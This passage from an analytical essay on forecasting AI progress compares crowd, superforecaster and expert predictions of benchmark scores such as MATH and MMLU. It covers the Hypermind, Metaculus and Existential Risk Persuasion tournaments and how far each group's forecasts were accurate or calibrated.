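Another forecast helps to test these explanations. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety Forecasting, a group with a good track record and an interest in AI, to predict the MATH score in 2026. Its members used software that did not limit the shape or width of the distribution. Minerva's 50.3% fell at about the 75th percentile of their forecast, so they had given only about a one-in-four chance to a higher score by 2026. Neither the cap nor low pay can explain that. The check is not fully independent, however, because Lifland also belonged to Samotsvety.

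Lifland (2022), in *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022*, reports that he finished 70th of the contest's 146 forecasters, slightly above average despite missing badly on MATH and MMLU. He blamed his own reasoning for the misses. He had underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, had drawn them to the field, and he had paid too little attention to how quickly scores tend to rise on new language benchmarks. On SuperGLUE, an earlier set of language tasks, AI systems passed the human score in about a year and a half. Another researcher, Owain Evans, pointed to LAMBADA, where the top score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release. Evans thought even a score of 80% on MATH deserved more than a 5% chance, though he admitted this was hindsight.

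Steinhardt doubted that specialists would have done better. He had found the forecasts for MATH aggressive, and he believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. At least one person had told his group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI systems could do. But neither he nor, as far as he knew, anyone else in the field had recorded a numerical forecast in 2021, so this comparison relies on memory.

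### The forecasts for 2023

Steinhardt urged researchers to register forecasts for the next round, and in July 2022 he registered his own. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) gives his percentiles and the reasoning behind them. He and his research group spent one hour listing considerations, looking up facts, making first estimates, discussing them and revising. Metaculus had opened two questions that month, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) and *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, with the same resolution rules as Hypermind's.

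He estimated the MATH score in several ways, one of which was to extend the trend. The record had risen by roughly 2.9 points a month since March 2021, and at that rate it would reach 85.1% by June 2023. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a big early jump, so he guessed that the record would rise at 60% of that rate and reach 71%.

He also considered what could raise the score. Generating many solutions to each problem and choosing the most common final answer had added almost 17 points to Minerva's score. In a smaller version of the model, at least one of 256 attempts was correct at least 68% of the time, so a better way of choosing between attempts could add more. More training on mathematics, better prompts and a larger or better-trained model could also help. He expected a gain of 21 points if a large organisation tried to improve on Minerva, which again gives 71%.

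Steinhardt also considered the chance that nobody would try to improve on MATH. He counted six record-setting language-model papers since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive at random at that rate, the chance of none in a year is e^(−1.7), or 18%. For major papers on mathematics he assumed 1.1 a year, which gives a 33% chance of none. After allowing for the link between the two kinds of paper, and for papers that might not report a MATH score, he put the chance of no significant progress at 12%.

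These estimates led him to a median of 71%. He raised it to 73% after seeing that the Metaculus crowd was at 74%. His final 10th and 90th percentiles were 55% and 90%.

On MMLU he relied more on the trend, because more groups had worked on it and progress had been steadier. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record at 67.5%, but Minerva did far better on the scientific and mathematical subjects, which make up 19 of the 57. A system with both strengths would gain

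(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points

and score 74.2%. Adding further likely improvements gave about 79%, while adding a year of progress at three-quarters of the past rate gave 85%. He settled on a median of 82%, after allowing for an 18% chance that no new leading language model would appear.

Results from OpenAI's GPT-4 settled both questions. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, and a version that OpenAI trained further on mathematics, described in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, scored 69.6% on MATH.

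| | MATH, June 2023 | MMLU, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "No change" from June 2022 | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind median, July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus median, 2022 | 74% | 83% |
| Past rate continues for a year | 85.1% | 81.9% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

The Metaculus figure for MMLU comes from a reader's comment on *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. The last MMLU forecast starts from the record of 67.5% and adds 1.2 points a month, which is Steinhardt's estimate.

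*AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the results fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast for MATH and the 66th percentile of his forecast for MMLU. He judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better than him, and that both had done better than the two panels that forecast the same benchmarks for 2024 in a 2022 tournament. He ranked Hypermind last, although he thought it had beaten him on MATH, where its narrower distribution still contained the result.

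Hypermind failed on MMLU, where the result again fell far outside the forecast distribution. Steinhardt had written in July that its forecasters' median looked too low, since combining two existing systems would beat it, and they had until 14 August to revise their forecasts. Google's Flan-PaLM reached 75.2% that autumn. One participant suspected that poorly informed forecasters had stayed close to the current score because Hypermind displayed it. He also asked whether some of the forecasts were left over from 2021, which would make the second miss partly a repeat of the first.

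The same participant had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. A registered forecast is a fair test only if the forecaster has no such access, and organisers usually have to trust that this is so.

The crowd's forecast for MATH got slightly worse as the deadline approached. By the end, the middle half of its distribution ran from 70.7% to 79.5%, with a median of 76.3%, and the result fell just below that range. Metaculus gave the crowd a baseline score of 7.1, where zero is the score for spreading probability evenly over the permitted range. On MMLU, the final median on Metaculus was 86.6% and the result was 86.4%, but GPT-4's score had probably been public for months by then, so the forecast of 83% from the year before is a better measure of the crowd's foresight.

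### Grading the reasons

Because Steinhardt had published his reasons, he could check whether the causes he had named had raised the MATH score. The table compares the gains he suggested in 2022, in percentage points, with his later estimates of each cause's contribution.

| Possible cause | Gain suggested in 2022 | Estimated effect by June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A better way than majority vote to choose among answers | 8, perhaps up to 25 | 0 |
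| More fine-tuning on mathematical text | about 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, perhaps up to 10 | 8 |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 4 | 4 |
| A larger model | about 2 | 5 |
| More general training data | not listed | 2 |

Scale mattered more than he had suggested. He had thought a larger model would be expensive and was not sure anyone would build one for this purpose, but GPT-4 was probably both larger and better trained than Minerva. The "better balance" in the table refers to the Chinchilla finding that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on.

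He was most clearly wrong about training data. He had estimated the gain from a larger model while holding the amount of training data fixed, although developers usually increase both together. He had also assumed that the next record-holder would do at least as much fine-tuning (extra training on a narrower set of material) as Minerva, but it used 1.5 billion tokens (fragments of text) related to mathematics, compared with Minerva's 26 billion. He had not considered that a new system could do less than Minerva in one respect and still set a record.

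The forecast for prompting is harder to grade. Steinhardt had expected researchers to find better ways of getting a model to write out its reasoning when it answers, but the gain seems to have come from training instead. OpenAI had GPT-4 generate step-by-step solutions, kept those with correct answers and trained the model on them. OpenAI said it did this only to make the format consistent, but earlier work had used a similar technique to raise accuracy on another mathematics benchmark, GSM8K, from 74% to 82%. Steinhardt put the effect at 8 points, within the range he had given, but conceded that he had probably been thinking of better prompting rather than training.

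The same paper described a better way of choosing among answers, which added about 10 points. Steinhardt excluded that result because OpenAI had used training data that the rules did not allow.

He called his reasoning on MATH "good but not great". He thought his reasoning on MMLU was fairly good, because he had expected the gains to come mainly from general improvements in language models, and GPT-4 set the record without any training aimed at the benchmark. He had slightly underestimated how much scale would contribute. He had also expected better prompting to help, but the record-setting result did not use it. The result also did not use retrieval, in which a system looks up stored information. He had given retrieval a 20% chance.

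### What the reasons add to the score

The results alone cannot show whether Steinhardt had a good predictive model. On MATH, his discounted trend and his list of causes both led to 71%. On MMLU, continuing the past rate for a year from the official record would have given 81.9%, almost exactly his median.

A forecaster who gives reasons for a number also predicts that certain changes will happen and that each will have roughly a certain effect. Readers can check those predictions even if the number turns out to be right. Steinhardt gave the example of a forecaster who correctly predicts the MATH score but expects better prompting to raise it, when the real cause is a bigger model. That forecaster would misunderstand the situation, and would probably go wrong once prompting improved without models getting bigger, or the reverse.

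Some of his own errors offset each other. His "easy to imagine" gains, taken at face value and with 4 points for step-by-step reasoning, add up to 23 points, compared with 18 in his later estimates. The totals differ by only 5 points because he overestimated some causes and underestimated others. The errors for individual causes add up to 23 points, ignoring whether they were too high or too low. The comparison is rough, since his figures were conditional guesses and he never expected all of them to come true, but it still shows that a forecast can score respectably with a mixed record on causes.

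This test provides only limited evidence. The later estimates are guesses, because OpenAI published few details of how it trained GPT-4 and nobody outside the company could remove one ingredient at a time and measure the difference. The estimates also sum to 18 points, but the score rose by 19.3. Broad categories such as "better step-by-step reasoning" are easy to count as successes afterwards, as the case of prompting shows.

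Steinhardt also judged the results and graded the reasoning behind his own forecast. The rules for MATH left ambiguous cases to his judgement, which he admitted was "perhaps a bit sketchy". He excluded the better method of choosing answers, which lowered the official result by about 10 points. Counting it would have moved the result from the 41st percentile of his forecast to roughly the 68th, so the ruling did not turn a bad forecast into a good one. When he graded his reasons, he was, if anything, harsh on himself about the total gain. He recalled that he had found a gain of 14 points easy to imagine, but the median he had registered for that line of reasoning was 21.

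He himself noted that two questions make a very small sample. The results were also not independent, because both depended on GPT-4. His agreement with the Metaculus crowd adds little evidence, since he had moved his MATH forecast towards the crowd's and left his MMLU forecast unchanged because it already matched.

### The questions for 2024 and 2025

Metaculus closed its MATH question on 29 June 2025 and planned to resolve it two months later. In October 2025 Metaculus still listed the question as unresolved, so it provides no official result for grading the last two dates.

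A separate Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), asked for the record by 1 January 2025 and resolved at 94.8%. OpenAI had reported a score of about 95% for its o1 model in September 2024. If the same result is eligible under Steinhardt's rules, the record for June 2025 must be at least that high. Hypermind's forecasters had predicted 52% in 2021. The Metaculus crowd predicted 88% in July 2022, which was much closer but still implied more than twice as many unsolved problems as o1 left.

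The June 2024 result on MATH may depend on whether an AI system is allowed to use a calculator or run code. By August 2023 researchers had reported 84.3% on MATH with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs, above the 83% that the Metaculus crowd had forecast for the following June. In the comments on *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, someone who had helped to collect the benchmark's human scores argued that such results should not count, because the original competitions ban calculators and a short program can solve many of the problems by trying every option. Another reader replied that the text of the Metaculus question did not rule them out. In his own 2022 forecast, Steinhardt had treated calculators as a legitimate source of improvement and given about even odds that someone would try one.

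By early 2025 the best models were also scoring above 90% on MMLU, where the crowd had forecast 88% for 2024 and 93% for 2025. Scores this close to the maximum made it hard to tell good forecasters from poor ones on either benchmark. The crowd's last median forecast for MATH in June 2025 was 97.2%, so the actual score could exceed it by at most 2.8 points.

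## The Metaculus AI Progress tournament

The 2023 forecasts for MATH and MMLU covered only two benchmarks, too few to show whether forecasters tend to err in one direction. Metaculus had opened a larger tournament in December 2020, with questions on AI benchmarks, computing hardware, research papers and the economy. Its results can therefore show whether a crowd misjudges AI progress in general or only some measures of it.

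### Prizes, questions and crowd forecasts

Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* tournament (2020) offered $50,000 in prizes and had three rounds of about 30 questions each. *Launching the Forecasting AI Progress Tournament* gives the horizons as six months, one year and two years. The five best forecasters in each round shared between $7,000 and $9,000, and the five best across all rounds shared $20,000. The remaining $6,500 was for essays on the long-term future of AI. The funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned the questions in 2019. It also recommended a $121,124 contract with Hypermind, which ran the questions in parallel.

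To qualify for a prize, participants also had to answer "out-of-sample" questions, Metaculus's term for those that would resolve after it had paid out. Metaculus wanted to record how accuracy changes with how far ahead people forecast, but the accuracy of these answers could not affect anyone's prize, so participants had little reason to spend time on them.

Metaculus produces two crowd forecasts. The Community Prediction is the recency-weighted median described earlier. The Metaculus Prediction also gives more weight to people with better records, then "extremises" the result, pushing it towards greater confidence to correct for known human biases.

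### How far the crowd beat chance

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the crowd's forecast (the Metaculus Prediction) as it stood when each question closed. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions he counted had resolved unambiguously, and all 69 asked for a number. He used Metaculus' logarithmic score, on which higher is better and an even spread of probability scores zero. The crowd averaged 0.70 on these questions, compared with 2.17 on all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus. If the logarithms are to base 2, the crowd typically gave the true value about 1.6 times the probability an even spread would, compared with 4.5 times for numerical questions across the site.

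Prieto concluded that the crowd had narrowly beaten chance. Peter Mühlbacher, a research scientist at Metaculus, objected in the comments on Prieto's post that the comparison was unfair because many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual for the site. He also warned against reading too much into the finding that only about 70% of the forecasts beat an even spread. Even a perfect forecast for the sum of two dice beats an even spread only two-thirds of the time, because the dice otherwise give one of the rarer totals.

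A few questions also have a large effect on the average. On four benchmark questions, the crowd's forecast had a sharp peak almost exactly at the result, and it scored more than 5 on each. Without those four, the tournament average drops to 0.37, and the average on the other 28 benchmark questions is 0.04, about the same as chance. Two questions about the price of graphics processors lower the average, which rises to 0.93 without them. The median score of 0.87 is a better guide to a typical question.

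The tournament had no resolved yes-or-no questions, but Metaculus had asked some in a separate set of AI questions in 2019 and 2020. The forecasters were a mix of top Metaculus performers and AI safety experts. On 23 yes-or-no questions they averaged 0.246, which on the same scale is the score for giving the actual outcome a 59% probability each time. On 11 numerical questions they averaged 1.77, much better than the tournament crowd. Prieto found no bias in either direction, though 34 questions may be too few to detect a moderate one.

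Other analyses of AI questions across the site disagreed. Grilo (2023), in *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions*, described the Community Prediction as close to random on yes-or-no AI questions, with a Brier score of 0.237, where answering 50% every time gives 0.25. Metaculus replied in *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* (2023) that this figure covered only some of the questions, and that the score on all 64 was 0.207. When Metaculus simulated outcomes assuming the crowd's probabilities were exactly right, the crowd scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so a mediocre score may mean that the questions were hard.

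Comparing forecasts with a mechanical baseline helps to separate the difficulty of the questions from the skill of the forecasters. Grilo (2023), in *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors*, built such a baseline by forecasting each question from the share of earlier questions in the same category that had resolved "yes".

| Brier score (lower is better) | AI questions | All questions |
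|---|---|---|
| Baseline from past "yes" rates | 0.248 | 0.247 |
| Community Prediction | 0.210 | 0.127 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.160 | 0.122 |

The baseline did equally badly on both sets of questions, so past "yes" rates were as useful for AI as for other topics. The Community Prediction improved on the baseline by 49% across the site but by only 15% on AI questions. Giving more weight to people with good records made little difference overall but raised the improvement on AI questions from 15% to 35%.

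On 88 numerical AI questions, the Community Prediction had a CRPS of 0.096, compared with 0.172 for an even spread (lower is better). The crowd's advantage is much clearer here than in Prieto's logarithmic scores, partly because the CRPS gives credit for near misses. On COCO, a benchmark for finding objects in pictures, the crowd's median for June 2021 was 57.4 and the result was 58.7. The median was only 1.3 too low, but the crowd had put half its probability between 57.3 and 57.6, and its logarithmic score was −2.6. Metaculus found similar overconfidence on the numerical AI questions where its predictions scored worst, and extremising made it worse.

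### Benchmarks compared with other measures

Prieto's main finding is that the direction of the crowd's errors differed among the four types of question. He calculated the percentile of the crowd's distribution at which each result fell, reversing the scale where a lower number meant faster progress. If the crowd was well calibrated, the results should be spread evenly over the percentiles, and the 69 results taken together were consistent with that. But benchmarks improved faster than the crowd expected, and it expected too much growth in computing and in the number of papers. It also expected slightly too much growth in the economic indicators, though that error was within the range of chance.

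| Type | Questions | Above the crowd's middle half | Inside it | Below it | Average percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 15 | 10 | 7 | 63 |
| Computing | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Papers | 17 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 23 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 37 |

The middle half of the crowd's forecast runs from its 25th to its 75th percentile, so a quarter of the results should be above it. Nearly half of the benchmark results were above it, compared with none of the 37 results of other types. The crowd's ranges for benchmarks were too narrow, since only 31% of results were inside the middle half. For the other types, 57% were inside, so those ranges were wide enough but tended to be centred too high.

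Prieto suggests that AI may improve surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while attention and economic effects lag behind. He also gives reasons to doubt this. Several computing questions used the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest have none of the graphics processors used for AI. The number of papers posted in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of a field.

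Two of the ten computing questions were about the United States' share of world supercomputing, which can rise even when the total does not grow. They were the only computing questions on which the result exceeded the crowd's median forecast, so dropping them would make the crowd's overestimate clearer.

### What a trend line would have predicted

Someone who extended past growth would have made much the same mistakes as the crowd in forecasting the number of papers. The crowd expected growth to continue and forecast about 9,580 papers on natural language processing between January 2021 and January 2022, but growth slowed and there were 8,066.

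Trend lines would have failed on hardware too. The crowd expected the best graphics processor for the money to deliver 69 points of performance per dollar on a standard test in January 2022, but the actual figure was 23. Supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners had driven prices up. Prieto considered both causes temporary and therefore treated the error as weak evidence of a lasting bias. Among the economic indicators, the crowd's forecast for a technology share fund was within 2% for June 2021 but 64% too high for February 2023, after the stock market fell in 2022.

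Over short periods, a trend line would often have predicted benchmark scores better than the crowd did. The crowd forecast almost no change on COCO in the four months before June 2021. A new record came about a month after the question closed, and the improvement was no larger than earlier ones on the benchmark. The crowd's forecast for an index of image-classification scores started near the eventual result of 120.9, then gradually fell to 115.5, probably because no new results appeared for a while.

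A record can't fall, so a forecast near the current score can only be right or too low, while a forecast of growth can also be too high. The best score on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, was 90.94 on all three of the tournament's dates. That was above the middle half of the crowd's forecast in June 2021, inside it in January 2022 and below it in February 2023, because the crowd had expected more progress by each later date.

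Splitting the results by date shows the same change across the benchmarks. The figures are average percentiles, so 50 means no bias.

| | June 2021 | January 2022 | February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 77 | 65 | 47 |
| Papers | 34 | 20 | 13 |

The crowd underestimated benchmark progress over a few months, but not at the two-year horizon. For papers, the overestimate grew with the horizon, as it would if forecasters had assumed too high a growth rate and the error had compounded. These errors are consistent with people staying close to the latest value when a series moves in occasional jumps and extending the growth rate when it moves smoothly. A general belief that AI moves slowly, or quickly, would have biased both sets of forecasts in the same direction. Nobody recorded the participants' reasoning, so how they made their forecasts is inferred from the pattern of errors.

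Some of the benchmark errors may have nothing to do with forecasters' views on AI. On Cityscapes, a test of labelling street scenes, the crowd's forecast stayed below an already published record the whole time the question was open. The rules for one language benchmark excluded AI models trained on extra data, and forecasters struggled to work out which scores counted.

Prieto found no sign that the crowd's logarithmic scores got worse at longer horizons, but his test could have missed a large effect. His 95% interval included changes in the score of up to 0.002 per day in either direction. Over the 615 days between the shortest and longest horizons, that adds up to 1.2, more than the crowd's average score.

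### How much 69 questions can show

The 32 benchmark questions come from 13 series, most of which appear two or three times, and a single record often settled more than one question. If the 32 questions were independent, the 95% interval for their average percentile would run from about 52 to 74, just excluding 50. With 13 independent questions and the same spread, it would run from 44 to 82, which includes 50, so the evidence that the crowd underestimated benchmarks is suggestive at best.

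The evidence for an overestimate is stronger for papers. The 17 questions cover six research fields, and six independent questions with the same spread would give an interval of about 3 to 42. But the fields may have slowed for the same reason, and many papers were counted more than once because the periods overlapped.

The choice of questions also limits the result. Seven of the 13 benchmark series tested vision, five tested language and one was an Atari game. A different selection could have changed the average, especially one with more of the language tasks on which large models were about to improve quickly. Most of the questions also resolved before or soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and Prieto thought the period that followed felt qualitatively different.

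An earlier study, Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (2021), found some evidence of the opposite bias. It covered 64 AI questions, using the crowd's forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life. Of 41 yes-or-no questions about whether some development would happen by a given date, the crowd expected about 17 to resolve "yes", and 11 did. The chance of 11 or fewer would be 2.5% if the questions were independent, but Dillon thought they probably were not. Some questions resolved "no" because nobody had tried, or because a team had met the technical target but had not submitted the result to a journal, which the rules required.

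Dillon found no bias in either direction on the numerical questions. Progress was faster than expected on eight of the 16 and slower on the other eight. But 14 of the results fell outside the middle 50% of the crowd's forecast, when only about eight should have, so these ranges were also too narrow.

Dillon also shows how selection can create an apparent bias. Six of the seven resolved questions about when something would happen had resolved earlier than the crowd expected, but questions about events that take longer were still open. Prieto's 69 questions largely avoid this problem because each had a fixed date.

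Prieto was about 80% confident that the crowd really had underestimated benchmark results up to 2023, but he expected forecasters to learn from this. In August 2023 Metaculus opened a question on whether the bias would continue. Metaculus' 2022 forecasts for MATH and MMLU had missed in opposite directions, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that a different group's median forecasts for AI research benchmarks were mostly accurate. Metaculus' more recent work doesn't settle whether the bias continued. The 11 analyses collected in *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which date from October 2024 to May 2026, measure how well AI systems forecast events in general and give no separate score for questions about AI.

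## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited specialists and skilled generalists and gave them the same questions, so their forecasts could be compared. The Metaculus tournament was open to anyone, so its scores cannot be used to tell whether specialists forecast AI progress better than skilled generalists. The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, ran from June to October and covered threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some of the questions run to 2100, but 38 of the 172 had known outcomes by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises how the participants did on those 38.

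### Participants and incentives

The tournament had 169 participants. Hadshar, who wrote up the forecasts of AI timelines with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but other accounts give 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. A "domain expert" is an expert answering a question in their own field. For example, an AI specialist is a domain expert on questions about the MATH benchmark but not on questions about the price of hydrogen.

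Participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate groups, and later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Participants debated and revised their forecasts through four stages, which ended on 31 October.

Forecasting contests usually pay for accuracy, but organisers cannot wait until 2100 to pay for forecasts about human extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments suit such questions badly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-run proxies are hard to find. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the XPT therefore rewarded participants for persuading others with their arguments, forecasting intermediate events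 such as a small pandemic, and guessing what other participants would forecast. Rewarding guesses about others' forecasts, known as reciprocal scoring, lets organisers pay people promptly, but it can also reward someone for knowing the prevailing opinion when that opinion is wrong.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. (The institute probably reached its total of 172 by counting a question once for each date it covered.) McCluskey also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he saw only a small fraction of the participants.

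Some of the AI questions had few answers from AI specialists. Hadshar reports that five domain experts answered whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by certain dates, and nine forecast the date of an advanced AI system. Between 27 and 34 superforecasters answered the same questions. If the benchmark questions drew similar numbers, the expert results below depend on fewer than ten people. The experts who stayed to the end were also a select group. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader cites dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

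### The AI outcomes

The institute reports the probability that each group assigned to the actual outcome of four AI questions. MATH and MMLU are the mathematics and general-knowledge benchmarks from Steinhardt's contest, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
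| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The Olympiad is an annual contest for secondary-school students. Tournament participants forecast the year in which an AI system would win gold. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, and the percentages in the table are the probabilities that participants had given to this happening by then.

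A forecaster who spreads her probability over every possible benchmark score gives almost none to any exact figure, such as 87.2%. For these questions, "the probability of the outcome" therefore makes sense only as the probability of a range, most naturally every score at least as high as the actual one. The domain experts' final forecast for MATH in 2024 had a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%. A bell-shaped curve with those two values puts 21.4% of its probability above a score of about 87%, so the actual score was probably close to that.

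A single low percentage like this is not necessarily a mistake, but all three benchmark results landed in the top 20.1% of the superforecasters' distributions. If the forecasts were calibrated, that would happen less than 1% of the time with independent results, and up to 20% of the time if the three scores always rose and fell together. For the experts, the range is 8% to 43.5%, which is weak evidence of bias.

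The three benchmark results still fell within the range the superforecasters thought plausible. In August 2023, with nearly an extra year of news, the Metaculus crowd gave about a 25% chance that the 2024 MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and about a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. Going by the institute's figures, neither score did, since the superforecasters had given a 9.3% chance to a MATH score at least as high as the actual result, and a 7.2% chance for MMLU.

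Both groups missed more clearly on the Olympiad, where they thought gold by 2025 was very unlikely. Their logarithmic penalties (3.77 and 2.45) are much further apart than their Brier penalties (0.95 and 0.84), as with the invented forecasters who gave 2% and 9%. One event is not enough to tell which group's probability was closer to the truth.

XPT forecasters underestimated MATH and MMLU scores about two years ahead, whereas the Metaculus crowd had not underestimated benchmark scores that far ahead. The choice of benchmarks may explain the difference, since many of the Metaculus questions were about vision, while the four XPT questions were about language and mathematics, where progress was fastest.

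The superforecasters also seem to have underestimated spending. Their median forecast for the cost of training an AI model by 2024 was $35 million, but Astral Codex Ten points to a leak that put GPT-4's training cost at $63 million. GPT-4 had appeared by March 2023, so if the leaked figure is right, spending had passed the forecast with more than a year left.

### How the superforecasters came to forecast MATH

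The superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH were much lower than their final ones. Most participants submitted first-stage forecasts around July 2022, when the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%. Google had published Minerva's score of 50.3% on 30 June. Many of the superforecasters had probably not seen that result, since someone who had would hardly have been 95% sure that the record would rise by less than five points in two years.

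The AI experts did not make the same mistake. They may have understood the field better, or have read about Minerva before submitting. Some superforecasters may also have run out of time during the first stage. The 9.3% in the table must come from later forecasts, because the first forecasts gave a total probability of only 5% to all scores above 55%.

By October the superforecasters had raised their forecasts for MATH considerably. At least one participant cited the Hypermind forecasters' miss on the benchmark as a reason not to underestimate future progress. Participants in the tournament generally failed to persuade one another. MATH was an exception, although the superforecasters may have changed their minds because of the news rather than one another's arguments.

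The teams' written summaries give some idea of how participants reasoned about AI. In one that Hadshar quotes, the main disagreement was between "projecting from very recent trends" and "taking the long view". Those who took the long view pointed to about 75 years of optimistic predictions that had overlooked the obstacles. Another team wrote that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI". These summaries were about AGI, but the same reasoning could also have led participants to expect slow progress on benchmarks.

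McCluskey's recollection supports this. He says many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and that he could not get them to look closely at why he disagreed. The institute's researchers, however, wrote that the superforecasters' doubts about AI risk did not come mainly from expecting technical progress to slow, and that the two groups hardly differed on benchmark scores for 2030. These accounts could both be right. Test scores cannot exceed 100%, which leaves little room for disagreement about 2030, even among people who disagreed about the next two years.

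### Two baselines that individuals failed to beat

The institute compared the participants with two simple algorithms. One predicted no change from the current value, and the other extended the current trend. On average, individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either algorithm.

The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, which would put it at about the 84th percentile of participants if individual scores follow a bell curve. The institute found weak evidence that the median beat the "no change" forecast and no evidence that it beat the trend forecast.

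Its summary only outlines the algorithms, but details such as their margins of error, the trend's starting date and how they handle impossible values could matter a great deal.

Both algorithms can be very sensitive to the date of the forecast, as the MATH benchmark shows. The day before Google published Minerva, either one would have forecast roughly 7% for 2024. A day later, the "no change" algorithm would have forecast 50.3%, and a trend line drawn from March 2021, at Steinhardt's 2.9 points a month, would have passed 100% before the end of 2023.

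If the 2024 result was near 87%, a forecast of no change from Minerva's score would have missed by about 37 points. A trend line capped at 100% would have missed by about 13, and the domain experts' median of 80% by about 7. On this question the experts would have beaten both algorithms, provided the algorithms used the latest record and the trend started in March 2021.

The Olympiad question has no series of past scores to extend. An algorithm that assumes no change would predict no gold medal, and so would one that extends a trend from years without one. Unless its designer had allowed for surprises, either algorithm would have given gold by 2025 a probability of almost zero, which is even worse than the superforecasters' 2.3%.

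Human forecasters might therefore be expected to have an advantage over these algorithms on AI questions. The institute's summary doesn't show whether they did, because it pools the AI questions with those on climate, nuclear weapons and biological threats, and gives no separate comparison for AI. For example, a forecaster could have a Brier score worse than that of "no change" by 0.02 on each of 34 questions and better by 0.15 on each of the four AI questions in the table. She would lose overall by an average of 0.002 per question, despite doing far better on AI. It is equally possible that the participants did worse than the trend line on AI and made up some of the loss on other questions.

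The institute says the algorithms did well because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and others were about slow-moving quantities whose trends continued.

When events are unlikely, a forecast of "no change" can often outscore human forecasters who judge the probabilities correctly. Suppose ten independent events each have a true probability of 3%. A forecaster who gives each one 3% is exactly right, but there is a 74% chance that none happens. If none does, an algorithm that always answers 0% gets a perfect score and beats her. The algorithm would lose heavily if even one event occurred, but a three-year record will often contain none. So the comparison is weak evidence of how well the participants judged rare dangers, and it is not evidence that trend lines forecast AI better than people do.

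### Why similar scores can hide different errors

The superforecasters and the domain experts were about equally accurate over the 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles on a bell curve, and the difference was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the third percentile.

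Scores on this scale are relative. The participants did much better than the public, but an error that everyone made, such as underestimating the chance of Olympiad gold, has little effect on the ranking.

The domain experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on average, but they made different errors. The experts gave higher probabilities to all four AI outcomes, while their forecasts for two climate technologies were further off than the superforecasters'.

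| Result in 2024 | Actual | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

Both groups expected hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon capture was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 60 times. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology.

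The experts may therefore have done better on AI because they understood well what drives AI progress, or because specialists tend to expect a lot from their own field. The probabilities alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The AI and climate experts were mostly different people, and six questions are too few to establish a general tendency.

### Short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk

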